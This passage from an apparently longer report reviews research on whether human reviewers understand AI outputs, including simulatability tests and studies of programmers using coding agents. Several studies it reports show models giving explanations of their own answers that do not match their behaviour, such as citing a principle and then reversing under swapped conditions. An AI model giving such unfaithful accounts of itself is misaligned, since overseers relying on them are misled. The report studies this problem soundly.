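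Shiffrin and colleagues argue more broadly that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, especially when they have a model that predicts well. One of their examples is Isaac Newton, who was asked in the 1690s which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. He calculated the right answer, but the reason he gave for it would have led to wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem. He would presumably have rated his understanding highly. A reviewer can likewise reach a correct verdict but give an explanation that sounds right and fails when the facts change slightly.

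In his reply, *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) objects that every scientific explanation is incomplete, so incompleteness alone should not count as an illusion. He would reserve the word for people who ignore contrary evidence or do not know how far their explanation reaches, and would expose their mistakes by having them commit to predictions that could fail. This seems the better standard for reviewers too. Nobody understands a large program completely, and a reviewer who knows which parts of a change remain unclear can ask for help with them. The danger is that a reviewer will rate their understanding highly without knowing that anything is missing.

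### People who receive explanations from an AI system

Many AI tools come with explanations of their results, and developers often evaluate these explanations by asking users whether they understand. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) applied Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to such a tool. Participants played private lenders on an invented website. A model used seven details of each loan request to estimate how likely the borrower was to miss a payment. A spreadsheet showed 16 requests at a time, with coloured cells showing how far each detail had moved the estimate up or down from the average of 32 per cent. For one borrower, having three or more dependants had lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points.

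The team supervised 40 people by video call and had another 107, all with university degrees, work alone online. The online group first spent five minutes looking at the predictions without any explanation. Everyone then explored the spreadsheet for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaved, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. After each of these stages, they rated their understanding on a seven-point scale. A 4 meant they understood the relative importance of the details, and a 7 meant they also understood how much each value mattered and how the details interacted.

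| Stage | Average rating, supervised | Average rating, online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online group rated its understanding above 4 on average before seeing any explanations. Seeing the coloured cells then raised that average by about 0.4 points. Chromik and colleagues did not test anyone's predictions before showing the explanations, so the rise could reflect real learning, a stronger feeling of understanding, or both. In the final test, supervised participants averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group averaged 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Both groups had learned something, but far less than their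 ratings suggested.

Writing an explanation lowered the ratings of supervised participants but hardly changed those of the online group. The online group spent an average of 3.8 minutes exploring the spreadsheet, compared with 9.8 for the supervised group. The online participants' predictions were further from the model's, yet they were more confident in them, and most reconsidered only after seeing their results. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to oneself corrects a false sense of understanding only in people willing to make the effort. This limit is important for organisations because a busy reviewer who has to fill in an explanation box probably resembles the online group more than the supervised one.

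The study had no comparison group that re-rated without taking the test, but the online ratings barely changed over two re-ratings, so repetition is unlikely to explain the final drop of a full point. That drop is easier to explain than the one Rozenblit and Keil found, since people who learn they got three questions out of eight right have good reason to lower their rating. The model was small, the lenders were amateurs, and a table of loans is much simpler than the work of a current AI system. Experienced reviewers might do better on familiar material, but they face systems that are much harder to understand.

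### People who ask a chatbot

The explanations in that study were coloured cells. Today's assistants explain in fluent prose and answer follow-up questions, which could give people a stronger feeling of understanding. The preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding* separates the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of the information it supplies. The researchers asked 102 university students to predict how well they could explain the answers to four questions. Before predicting, one group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned answers the researchers had fixed in advance. Another group read the same texts without a chatbot, and a control group received no material. All the students then wrote their explanations and rated them.

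The gap between students' predictions and their later judgments of their own explanations was largest in the chatbot group. Those students also wrote less accurate explanations than the students who had just read the texts. The two groups had the same information, so the difference can't be due to chatbot errors or better texts. Perhaps people read more carefully when they aren't in a conversation, or try less hard to remember an answer they could ask for again, but the experiment doesn't test either possibility.

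The result suggests that an assistant can give correct explanations and still leave the reviewer knowing less than a written document would. The study needs repeating on a larger scale before anyone relies on this result. The 102 students were split into three groups, so each group had only about 34 people if the groups were equal. The four general questions were also very different from a change to a program. Finally, the students had no responsibility for the answers, whereas a reviewer may have to defend an approval later.

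Two studies from 2026, by contrast, found that people who had used ChatGPT were less confident in their ability to explain things than people who had not. The first involved 223 students at the University of New Hampshire and the second 290 people recruited online. Some participants used ChatGPT to find answers to a set of questions, while the rest thought about the questions without outside help. Everyone then saw new, unrelated questions and judged how well they could explain the answers. The result was unexpected, because earlier research had found that searching the internet for answers made people more confident.

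The New Hampshire result doesn't contradict the experiment with 102 students, since people may feel too sure about what a chatbot has just explained and less sure about everything else. That would fit Meyers and colleagues' finding that an experience with one topic changes the ratings of other topics. Alternatively, ChatGPT may have had no effect on confidence, and the other group may have become more confident because it had just practised thinking through questions unaided. The lower confidence may or may not have been justified, because people's judgments of how well they can explain something don't measure their ability to explain it. The work was an undergraduate thesis and is best treated as a first result.

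Given these experiments, it is risky to judge an assistant by asking reviewers to rate their understanding before and after it is introduced. Their ratings could rise because the assistant's prose is easy to read, or fall because they have started to doubt what they can do without it, even if their understanding of the outputs has not changed. The same applies to programmers who rate their understanding of code that an AI agent wrote for them.

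### Using the procedure in a review

An organisation can adapt the procedure to its own reviews if it treats the ratings as the least important result. The scale should describe the kind of work under review, as Chromik and colleagues' scale did, and should cover the reviewer's understanding of the mechanism. For the merged file described earlier, where an AI system kept the newer of two versions, a 1 could mean that the reviewer can repeat the summary, a 4 that they know why the newer version was right, and a 7 that they know which other programs depend on the choice and what would make it wrong.

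Reviewers rate how well they understand each change when they approve it. An examiner later picks a few of those changes at random, because picking the ones with high ratings could introduce regression to the mean. With the assistant switched off, the reviewer writes out how each selected change works, step by step, and marks every gap in the explanation. The examiner then asks a what-if question that has a definite answer.

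Next the reviewer reads a reference explanation. Psychologists can look up how a zipper works, but there may be no reliable explanation of a change that an AI system has just made. Ylikoski makes a similar point about scientists, who have no expert answer to check their own against. Someone who knows the code therefore has to write the reference and check it. The assistant's summary is unsuitable because the reviewer may have picked up a mistake from it.

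Finally, reviewers again rate their understanding of the change, along with a few others they approved but did not explain. Some colleagues should rate twice without explaining anything. Suppose ratings fall by an average of 1.3 points for the explained changes, 0.9 for the unexplained ones and 0.4 among the colleagues who only rated. Then only about 0.4 of a point, the difference between 1.3 and 0.9, is specific to the changes that reviewers tried to explain. Individual ratings vary too much to apply this subtraction to one person, so it can only be used for a whole department.

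Supervised participants in the loan study took about 11 minutes to write their explanation and 7 to answer the questions, so an engineer with 40 changes a day to review could do this for only a small sample. The engineer should also see the results, because for people in a hurry, seeing the results had more effect than writing the explanation.

The answers and the gaps are much better evidence of understanding than the ratings. Two reviewers who both choose a 5 may mean different things by it, and reviewers whose manager reads the ratings have a reason to rate themselves highly. A large drop in a rating doesn't prove that the reviewer understood little, since an expert may lower a rating after noticing a subtle problem that a novice would miss. A rating that stays the same is just as ambiguous, because it could come from a reviewer who understood the change or from one who put no thought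 into the explanation.

The exercise can still be worth doing for its effect on the reviewer. In the loan study, 85 per cent of supervised participants and 69 per cent of those online agreed that it had helped them assess their own understanding. A reviewer who has just written "GAP" between two steps knows which lines to read again. The benefit may fade, though. When Wilson had people go through the procedure twice, a week apart, their ratings fell more the second time than the first, so one session had evidently not stopped them overrating themselves.

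Low ratings are more directly useful. People sometimes underestimate what they know, but few reviewers have a motive to say they don't understand something they are about to approve. If a reviewer chooses a 2, the organisation can hold the change until the reviewer has looked again or a colleague has taken over. If the reviewer did understand the change, this delays it by only a few minutes.

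## Asking reviewers to predict what the system will do

The lenders in the loan study predicted what the model would do much less accurately than their self-ratings suggested. Predictions are better evidence than ratings because they can turn out to be wrong. They are also easier to mark than written explanations, since a tester can check a prediction by running the system, while judging an explanation takes someone who knows the code.

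Simulatability is how well a person or another AI model can predict a system's outputs, usually after seeing an explanation of them. Researchers call the predictor the "simulator". A prediction test mainly measures understanding of the system rather than of the subject matter.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

The test has two forms, which *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) adapted from earlier work by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the system's output for that input, then predicts the output for an altered version of it.

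In a forward question about merges, reviewers would see two conflicting versions of a file and predict which one the system will keep. In a counterfactual question, they would see a merge in which the system kept the newer version, and predict which it would have kept if the older version had contained a comment warning against removing it. A general impression of the system helps less with the counterfactual question, because reviewers have to know whether such a comment affects the system's choice.

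If the simulator also gets an explanation, the explanation must not reveal the answer. For example, an explanation of why the system kept the newer version reveals which version it kept. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another.

### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) used counterfactual simulation to score explanations that language models write for their own answers. In one example, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich containing bacon, in Casablanca. It answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. Anyone who believed this would expect GPT-4 to answer "yes" again when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no".

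The team had language models write several altered questions for each explanation. The simulator predicted the system's answer to each one, or set it aside if the explanation did not imply any answer. Let *S* be the set of altered questions that remain, and |*S*| their number. For each question *x′* in *S*, let *h*(*x′*) be the simulator's prediction and *o*(*x′*) the system's actual output. Then:

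precision = (number of *x′* in *S* for which *h*(*x′*) = *o*(*x′*)) / |*S*|

generality = 1 − average of α(*x′*, *x″*) over all pairs of different questions in *S*

Here α measures how similar two questions are, for example by the share of words they have in common. Precision is the share of predictions that match what the system does, and generality is the variety of questions the explanation helps to answer. If an explanation implies answers to six of ten altered questions and the system gives five of those answers, its precision is 5/6. If all six questions are about pork in Casablanca, its generality is low. An explanation needs both, because one that covers only trivial variations on a question can easily have perfect precision.

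The explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged about 80 per cent precision on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give about 50. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (about 0.02, compared with 0.38 between different people's plausibility ratings). Both models are long out of date, but the result is a warning against choosing an assistant because its explanations sound right.

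Precision also does not reveal how much the explanation contributed. The simulator might have made the same predictions without it.

### Predicting with and without the explanation

Later studies deal with this by having the simulator predict twice. In the first phase, the simulator sees the original input, the system's output and the altered input, and predicts the new output. In the second phase, the simulator also sees the explanation and predicts again. The tester then runs the system on the altered inputs and marks both sets of predictions:

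gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The gain measures how useful the explanation is. The score from the first phase is more relevant to an organisation that wants to know what a reviewer already understands about a system. People may also improve because they see the same material twice, so a comparison group should predict twice without an explanation.

Both scores depend on which inputs the tester chooses. Suppose a tester alters 100 merges and runs the system on them. The system keeps the newer version in 85 cases and makes the right choice in 90, as the third column of this table shows. The fourth column is for a balanced set of 100 merges that the tester picks from a larger collection.

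| Version the system kept | Right version | Ordinary sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer | Newer | 77 | 25 |
| Newer | Older | 8 | 25 |
| Older | Older | 13 | 25 |
| Older | Newer | 2 | 25 |

One reviewer predicts "newer" every time and scores 85 on the ordinary sample. A second knows the product well, works out the right version for each merge and assumes the system will choose it. This reviewer scores 90 knowing only that the system is usually right. A third has learned some of the system's habits and correctly predicts four out of five merges of every kind, including the system's mistakes, but scores 80, the lowest of the three.

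On the balanced sample, the first two reviewers score 50, which is no better than guessing, and the third still scores 80. This is why Hase and Bansal balanced their test items between cases the system got right and cases it got wrong. But a balanced sample can take many runs to build. If only 2 merges in 100 are of the rarest kind, the tester has to run about 1,250 merges to find 25 of that kind.

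The size of the gain also depends on the starting score, since a reviewer who begins at 90 can gain at most 10 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A reviewer whose prediction accuracy rises from 60 to 70 per cent has a normalised gain of 10/40, or 25 per cent. One who rises from 90 to 92 per cent has a similar normalised gain, 20 per cent, from only two more correct predictions per 100. Normalised gain is therefore least reliable when reviewers already predict well.

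### How much explanations help people

Hase and Bansal asked 32 students to predict the outputs of two small models and collected more than 2,100 predictions. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students studied 16 examples, made predictions, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then predicted again. Of the five kinds of explanation tested, a method that gives each detail in a personal record a weight improved accuracy the most, by 11 percentage points.

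Most of the other improvements were too small to distinguish from chance. Of the 20 comparisons in the main results, two were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and chance alone would produce about one. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped in the counterfactual test, which is another reason to distrust ratings.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) tested prose explanations, which those models did not give. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. They then saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again.

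Between the two phases, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, which is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be chance. The explanations made them much more confident in their predictions, raising their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest why the gain was so small. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question, but helped little when the follow-up changed a condition they had not mentioned. Explanations sometimes misled volunteers. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

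### Why studies with model simulators disagree

Testing people is slow, so most recent studies have AI models make the predictions instead, and their results vary widely. Mayne and colleagues obtained the most favourable results in February 2026. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make yes-or-no judgments about short descriptions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. Five other models then predicted how each judgment would change across 7,000 pairs of original and altered descriptions. Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11 to 37 per cent in normalised terms.

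Some of that gain may have little to do with understanding the model. Without explanations, the simulators predicted far too many changes in the answer. They wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 per cent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to between 12 and 20 per cent. Reminding them that small alterations often make no difference might have achieved part of the same improvement.

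Mayne and colleagues also counted explanations that led all five simulators to the wrong prediction, which made up about 6 to 15 per cent of the total, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reviewer who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight on again.

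*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) reported a much less favourable result. The team looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and altered the prompts to find its causes. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a short function could return. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the team renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 responses.

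The simulators read a conversation and predicted whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. None of the five simulators predicted better with explanations from the two models under study than with the conversation alone. The team then trained both models to explain their behaviour, using the results of thousands of such investigations. The trained models' explanations helped weak simulators and hurt strong ones. Their confident, specific claims were often wrong. The strong simulators already predicted well from the conversation, and they were capable enough to reason from a false claim to a wrong prediction.

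The two studies differ most in their material. Mayne and colleagues used tidy descriptions with a handful of details, so an explanation could name the few that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues chose cases because the behaviour was surprising, and the conversations were often long, with many possible causes. Models can also overlook a cause. In one of these cases, a model had to choose two shows from a list of 14. When *Phineas and Ferb* came first in the list, the model chose it in all 30 responses and gave the show's fame as its reason. When the team moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 out of 30.

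How much explanations help also depends on the strength of the simulator. In the February study, the three weaker simulators gained 11 or 12 points from explanations, and the two stronger ones gained about 5. The August study included Claude Opus 4.8, which was stronger than any of these and had less to gain. Reviewers checking an AI system's unusual failures are closer to the situation in the August study, so they can't count on the system's own explanations to help them predict what it will do.

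The form of an explanation also affects how much it helps with prediction. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared several forms using 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages of text. A simulator, itself a model, predicted the exact answers of three small models. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised the simulator's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4 points. Quoting the sentence that had most influenced the answer raised it by 10 to 17 points, but the gain fell to about 2 points when another model rewrote this evidence in more fluent prose.

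The January study found no clear difference between step-by-step reasoning and explanations written afterwards. Its yes-or-no questions required general knowledge. The June study asked questions to be answered from a passage, which did not always contain the answer. Step-by-step reasoning could show that a model had identified the answer as missing, which helps predict how it will handle another question about the same passage.

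A simulator's predictions can improve a lot without the simulator having learned about the particular system. In the June study, one model's reasoning improved predictions of that model's answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by 18 points. In the February study, explanations from a different model gave about nine tenths of the normalised gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the task. Similarly, a reviewer who predicts better after reading the assistant's explanation may have learned more about the product than about the AI system.

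### Whether models can stand in for people

If AI models predicted as people do, an organisation could test an assistant's explanations on thousands of cases without using reviewers' time. The evidence that they do is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human simulators about as well as the humans agreed with one another. In the January study by Hong and Roth, however, a model's predictions matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Explanations raised the stronger model simulator's accuracy by about 15 points and the weaker one's by about 31, far more than the 2 points for people.

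Chen and colleagues gave their human simulators a narrower task. After passing a qualifying exam, the simulators judged only whether an explanation implied an answer, under rules about when to use their own knowledge. The volunteers in January could follow any hunch, but they had to guess every time. The model simulators first checked whether an answer could be inferred, so part of the models' gain may come from attempting more questions. A reviewer at work is more like the volunteers than like Chen's human simulators.

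Model simulators may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had models predict how a smaller system would sort texts into categories, such as the emotion in a comment or the profession in a biography. The system had got half the test items wrong, so a simulator that always gave the right category would score 50 per cent. On several sets of texts, simulators scored above 70 per cent when given only a task description and the category names, without an explanation or any examples of the system's behaviour.

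To score 70 per cent on such a test, a simulator must reproduce at least 40 per cent of the system's errors. The simulators evidently had trouble with the same texts as the system and made many of the same mistakes. Even on a balanced test, therefore, a person who makes the same mistakes as the system would also score well without understanding it.

Researchers have tried to prevent this by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the simulator has to learn from the explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that explanations can then score well by revealing which category each label stands for. A useless explanation they devised, which only named the category, scored higher than every genuine method. Their simulators were small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make more use of explanations. Even so, a good score from a model simulator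 is poor evidence that a person would understand. Model simulators are more useful for checking the test. If a model that has never seen the system scores well, the items are too easy to answer without knowledge of the system.

### Choosing the altered inputs

The choice of follow-up questions can affect how well people predict a system's answers more than whether they see an explanation. In the January study, people predicted 82 per cent of GPT-4's answers correctly when the follow-up only changed a word such as "all" to "some", but 36 per cent when it reversed an assumption in the original question. An organisation could make its reviewers look knowledgeable or ignorant by choosing one kind or the other, so a claim that reviewers can predict a system is hard to interpret without the questions they were asked.

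Mayne and colleagues recommend changing more than one detail at a time, because details can interact, but staying close to the original. They used real records that differed from the original in at most two details. Editing records freely can produce nonsense, such as a patient whose medical details contradict each other. If the new case is too distant, the test begins to measure what the simulator knows beyond the explanation. For example, if a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs more grams, and the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the simulator has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. For a merge, suitable changes might include swapping the dates of the two edits or adding a second program that uses the old address.

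Some of the alterations should look as though they might change what the system does but have no effect on it. Otherwise, a reviewer could score well by predicting a change every time. Karvonen and colleagues took these alterations from hypotheses they had tested and rejected.

The tester also needs to know what the system would usually do. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different outputs, and different explanations, for an identical input, so a reviewer could make a sensible prediction and be wrong because of one unusual run. Karvonen and colleagues ran each version of a prompt 30 times. They counted an alteration as making a difference if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moved the rate by 15 or less. They left out everything in between. This makes the marking fairer but removes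 the borderline cases that a reviewer may find hardest.

Whether to use ordinary or rare cases depends on what the organisation wants to know. Ordinary cases show how well a reviewer can predict the system in daily work, but they contain few failures. Poché and colleagues advise including extra errors, because these are the cases where the system's behaviour differs most from getting the answer right. A score from such a set is a poor measure of everyday accuracy, so it is best to report the two kinds of case separately.

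Yes-or-no answers are easy to mark, but much of what reviewers see is code or prose, and nobody can predict a whole program word for word. Chen and colleagues suggest showing the simulator the system's real output among several fakes and asking which one is real. The fakes have to differ from the real output in the behavior being tested. For instance, if the test is whether a reviewer knows how a system handles missing data, every option should be competent code, and only the handling of missing data should vary.

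### Prediction and real decisions

A reviewer who can predict what a system will do may still not use that knowledge when deciding whether to accept its output. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compares the two tasks. Participants were shown photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a certain level. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

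In one experiment, 183 people predicted an AI's decisions about the fat content of meals. They were right 64 per cent of the time, whether the explanations showed similar meals or ingredients. In another, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw explanations. When the advice was wrong, they still gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time if they saw similar meals, but only 48 per cent if they saw ingredients. The prediction test had not revealed this difference.

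Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, because they cannot answer without it. People making a real decision can skip the explanation and take the advice, and are more likely to do so when the explanation takes effort to understand. The participants were online workers spending about ten minutes on an unfamiliar task, but the team repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The reasoning also applies to a busy engineer, who may not make the effort at work that a prediction test demands.

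A reviewer can also predict well from habit. Someone who has watched the merge system for a year may know that it nearly always keeps the newer version without knowing why. Altering the input can reveal this if habit and knowledge of the cause lead to different predictions. An engineer who had only noticed that Gemma 3 gets the random-number function wrong would expect the mistake to remain after the names were changed, while one who knew that "max" and "min" were causing it would expect it to disappear. The alteration has to be new to the engineer, because anyone who had already seen both versions could answer from memory.

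Even a reviewer who knows the cause of an output may not recognise it as a mistake. The engineer could correctly predict that Gemma 3 will give the range as 2 to 9 and still believe it is correct. To check for this, the tester has to ask the engineer what the function actually returns.

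## Asking reviewers to explain an output and answer questions about it

Prediction tests mainly measure how well reviewers know the system. To find out whether a reviewer understands a particular output, such as the merged file or the function that Gemma 3 got wrong, an examiner has to ask about that output. The examiner can usually check the answers by running the code, but each output needs its own questions.

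### Types of question

Most comprehension tests for code draw on five types of question:

- *Recall*: the reviewer says what the output contains, such as which files a change touches. A wrong answer suggests that the reviewer did not look closely. A right one is weak evidence, because people can remember names without knowing what the named parts do.
- *Purpose*: the reviewer says what a piece of code is for. This shows whether they have put the parts together, unless a descriptive name gives the answer away. The exam questions that Smith and Zilles (2023) studied in *Code Generation Based Grading* avoid this by calling the function "foo".
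- *Tracing*: the reviewer works out what the code does with a particular input. This catches misreadings, but a patient person can follow code step by step without seeing what it is for.
- *Effect of a change*: the reviewer says what would happen if a line of the code, or the data it receives, were different. These are Woodward's what-if questions, and they come closest to testing whether someone knows why the code works.
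- *Extension*: the reviewer adds a feature without the assistant. This shows whether they can use what they know, but the result also depends on their programming skill and on the quality of the code they start from.

Some tests add debugging questions, in which the reviewer looks for a fault. All of these question types except tracing are easy to adapt to other kinds of output. For an AI-written summary of a medical record, a change question might be "Which recommendation would no longer hold if the patient's kidney function were normal?"

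### A sample test for one function

Suppose an AI assistant writes the Python function below and summarises it as "Returns the most recent price for each item", and an engineer approves it.

```python
def latest_prices(updates):
    latest = {}
    for item, price, day in updates:
        if item not in latest or day > latest[item][1]:
            latest[item] = (price, day)
    return {item: price for item, (price, day) in latest.items()}
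```

Each update consists of an item, a price and a day number. The function goes through the updates once and keeps, for each item, the price with the highest day number so far. An examiner could ask these questions:

| Type | Question | Correct answer | Does the summary give the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Does the function sort the updates by day? | No, it compares each update with the one it has kept | No |
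| Purpose | What is the function for? | Finding each item's most recent price | Yes |
| Tracing | Tea costs 3 on day 1, then 4 on day 5, then 2 in another update for day 5. What price does the function return? | 4, because the last update is not from a later day | No |
| Effect of a change | What would it return for the same updates if ">" became ">="? | 2, because a later update for the same day would now replace the earlier one | No |
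| Effect of a change | What if the days arrived as text, and tea had one price for "9" and another for "10"? | The price for "9", because in alphabetical order "10" comes before "9" | No |
| Extension | Make the function ignore updates after a given day. | The new condition has to apply to every update, including the first one for an item | No |

An engineer who had read only the summary could confidently answer only the purpose question. The tracing question depends on a tie, which the summary does not mention. In the extension task, a hasty engineer might add the new condition to the end of the existing "if" line. Python would then apply it only to items that already have a price, so an item whose first update is too late would still get through.

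### Students questioned about their own code

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) used questions like these in *(Im)Paired Programming* to test whether people understand code they produced with an AI agent. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. They randomly assigned some students a coding agent that edited the files directly. The others got a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The students had 50 minutes, and nobody told them that questions would follow.

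Each student then answered 12 questions that a newer model, GPT-5.2, had tailored to the code they submitted. While answering, they saw only the code snippets in the questions.

| Question type | Correct, agent users | Correct, chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: select names that occur in the code | 70% | 79% |
| Recall: pick one's own code from two equivalent versions | 59% | 96% |
| Purpose of a snippet | 63% | 86% |
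| Effect of a change | 74% | 75% |

Averaged over the four question types, agent users got about 67 per cent right and chatbot users about 84 per cent. Most of this large gap comes from questions that are a poor test of understanding. When students had to pick their own code from two versions, agent users did only slightly better than guessing. But people recognise lines they have typed, and a reviewer can understand a function without remembering which of two equivalent forms it took. The 23-point gap on purpose questions is more worrying.

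There was no gap on the change questions. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding the code. Scores were only about 75 per cent, so ease is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The experiment shows that agent users knew less about what was in their code and what it was for, but not that they were worse at working out what would change its behaviour.

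The main program file also averaged 125 lines for agent users and 83 for chatbot users, so agent users had more to remember, and they had spent less time on it. Both differences result from using an agent, but a reviewer who spent more time on a shorter change might do better.

The agent users' games met more of the requirements, but how well a game worked was almost no help in predicting how well its author understood it. A statistical model based on students' background knowledge and the tool they used explained 40 per cent of the variation in comprehension scores, and adding the quality of the game raised this only to 42 per cent. Chatbot users who knew more about web programming built better games, while nearly all agent users built games that worked well, whatever they knew. A manager who judged engineers by whether their agent-written changes worked would miss the same differences in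 understanding.

Finally, all the students had 20 minutes to extend their games, with access to the chatbot but not the agent. They had to add a reset button, coloured symbols and a new way to win. Students who had used the agent earlier did about as well as those who had used the chatbot, apparently because two effects cancelled out. Balepur and colleagues estimate that better starting code raised the agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, while poorer comprehension lowered them by about 20. The second estimate is less certain because the team assigned the tools at random but could not assign comprehension. An organisation that uses extension tasks should give everyone the same starting code, because good code may otherwise hide poor understanding.

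Comprehension scores also varied with how students reviewed the agent's edits. Some students sent their next request without deciding on the last edits, which accepted them automatically. They averaged 62 per cent on the comprehension questions, compared with 78 per cent for those who accepted the edits file by file. The groups had only six and seven students, and the file-by-file group knew more web programming to begin with, but the difference remained after the team adjusted for that. Even the file-by-file group scored lower than the average chatbot user.

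Agent users said they understood their code less well than chatbot users did, yet they preferred the agent. Even students who had used the chatbot rated the agent 3.9 out of 5 as a choice for future tasks and the chatbot 2.7. So users' satisfaction with an assistant is not evidence that it helps them understand.

The students' ratings of their own understanding explained about a third of the variation in their comprehension scores, more than the earlier evidence on self-ratings would suggest. Some of this correlation may reflect the difference between the two groups. Such a correlation can help rank people, but it doesn't show whether any of them understood enough.

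### Developers, existing code and code reading

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 people, mostly professional or freelance developers, had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request, but this group was not significantly faster. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on debugging questions, perhaps because people without AI had met more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

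The quiz tested what people had learned about the library, not how well they knew the code they had submitted. A developer who already knew the library might lose much less by using an assistant.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) studied work on existing code, which is closer to what most engineers do. Fifteen graduate students added features to a web application of about 3,800 lines, first without GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and then with it. With Copilot, they passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automated tests, up from 4.2, but their scores on questions about the application did not improve. One student passed nine tests with Copilot but got no points on the questions about what removing a piece of code would do.

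All 15 students used Copilot second, when they already knew the application and had seen one round of questions. Both advantages should have raised their scores, so the order may have hidden some harm from Copilot. With so few students, the team could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

In these three experiments, people used AI to write code. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, by White, Rose and colleagues (2026), is closer to assisted review because its 20 participants, all novice programmers, only read code. They studied Java snippets of 30 to 70 lines, with help from Google's Gemini on half of the snippets, and then answered four questions about each snippet without Gemini. Their scores were almost identical whether or not they had studied the snippet with AI.

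This result is less reassuring than it seems because the questions were easy. Participants got all four right on about half the snippets, which left little room for the tool to make a difference. The code also stayed on the screen while they answered.

White and colleagues also measured mental effort, using a small motor that vibrated every few seconds until the participant pressed a button. People react more slowly when their main task takes more attention. Participants reacted 11 per cent more slowly with AI but did not rate the work as any harder. This extra effort does not show that they understood less, and part of it may have come from moving between two screens.

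| Study | Participants | AI tool | Score with AI | Score in comparison condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | Agent (GPT-4.1) | 67% | 84% (chatbot with snippets only) |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | Chat assistant (GPT-4o) | 50% | 67% |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students | GitHub Copilot | 48% | 52% |
| White and colleagues | 20 novices | Gemini | 81% | 81% |

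None of the four studies found that AI help improved comprehension, and the two larger ones found that it harmed it. The tests differ too much to compare the percentages across rows. Three of the four used students, and the sessions lasted a couple of hours at most. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are also long out of date. Newer agents need less help from users, which could leave people knowing even less about the result, but the agents may also write code that is easier to read. None of the studies tested experienced engineers reviewing changes to a product they knew well, which is the situation that matters most to AI companies.

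### Ways of using AI that go with better comprehension

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the people who had used AI and sorted them into six groups:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
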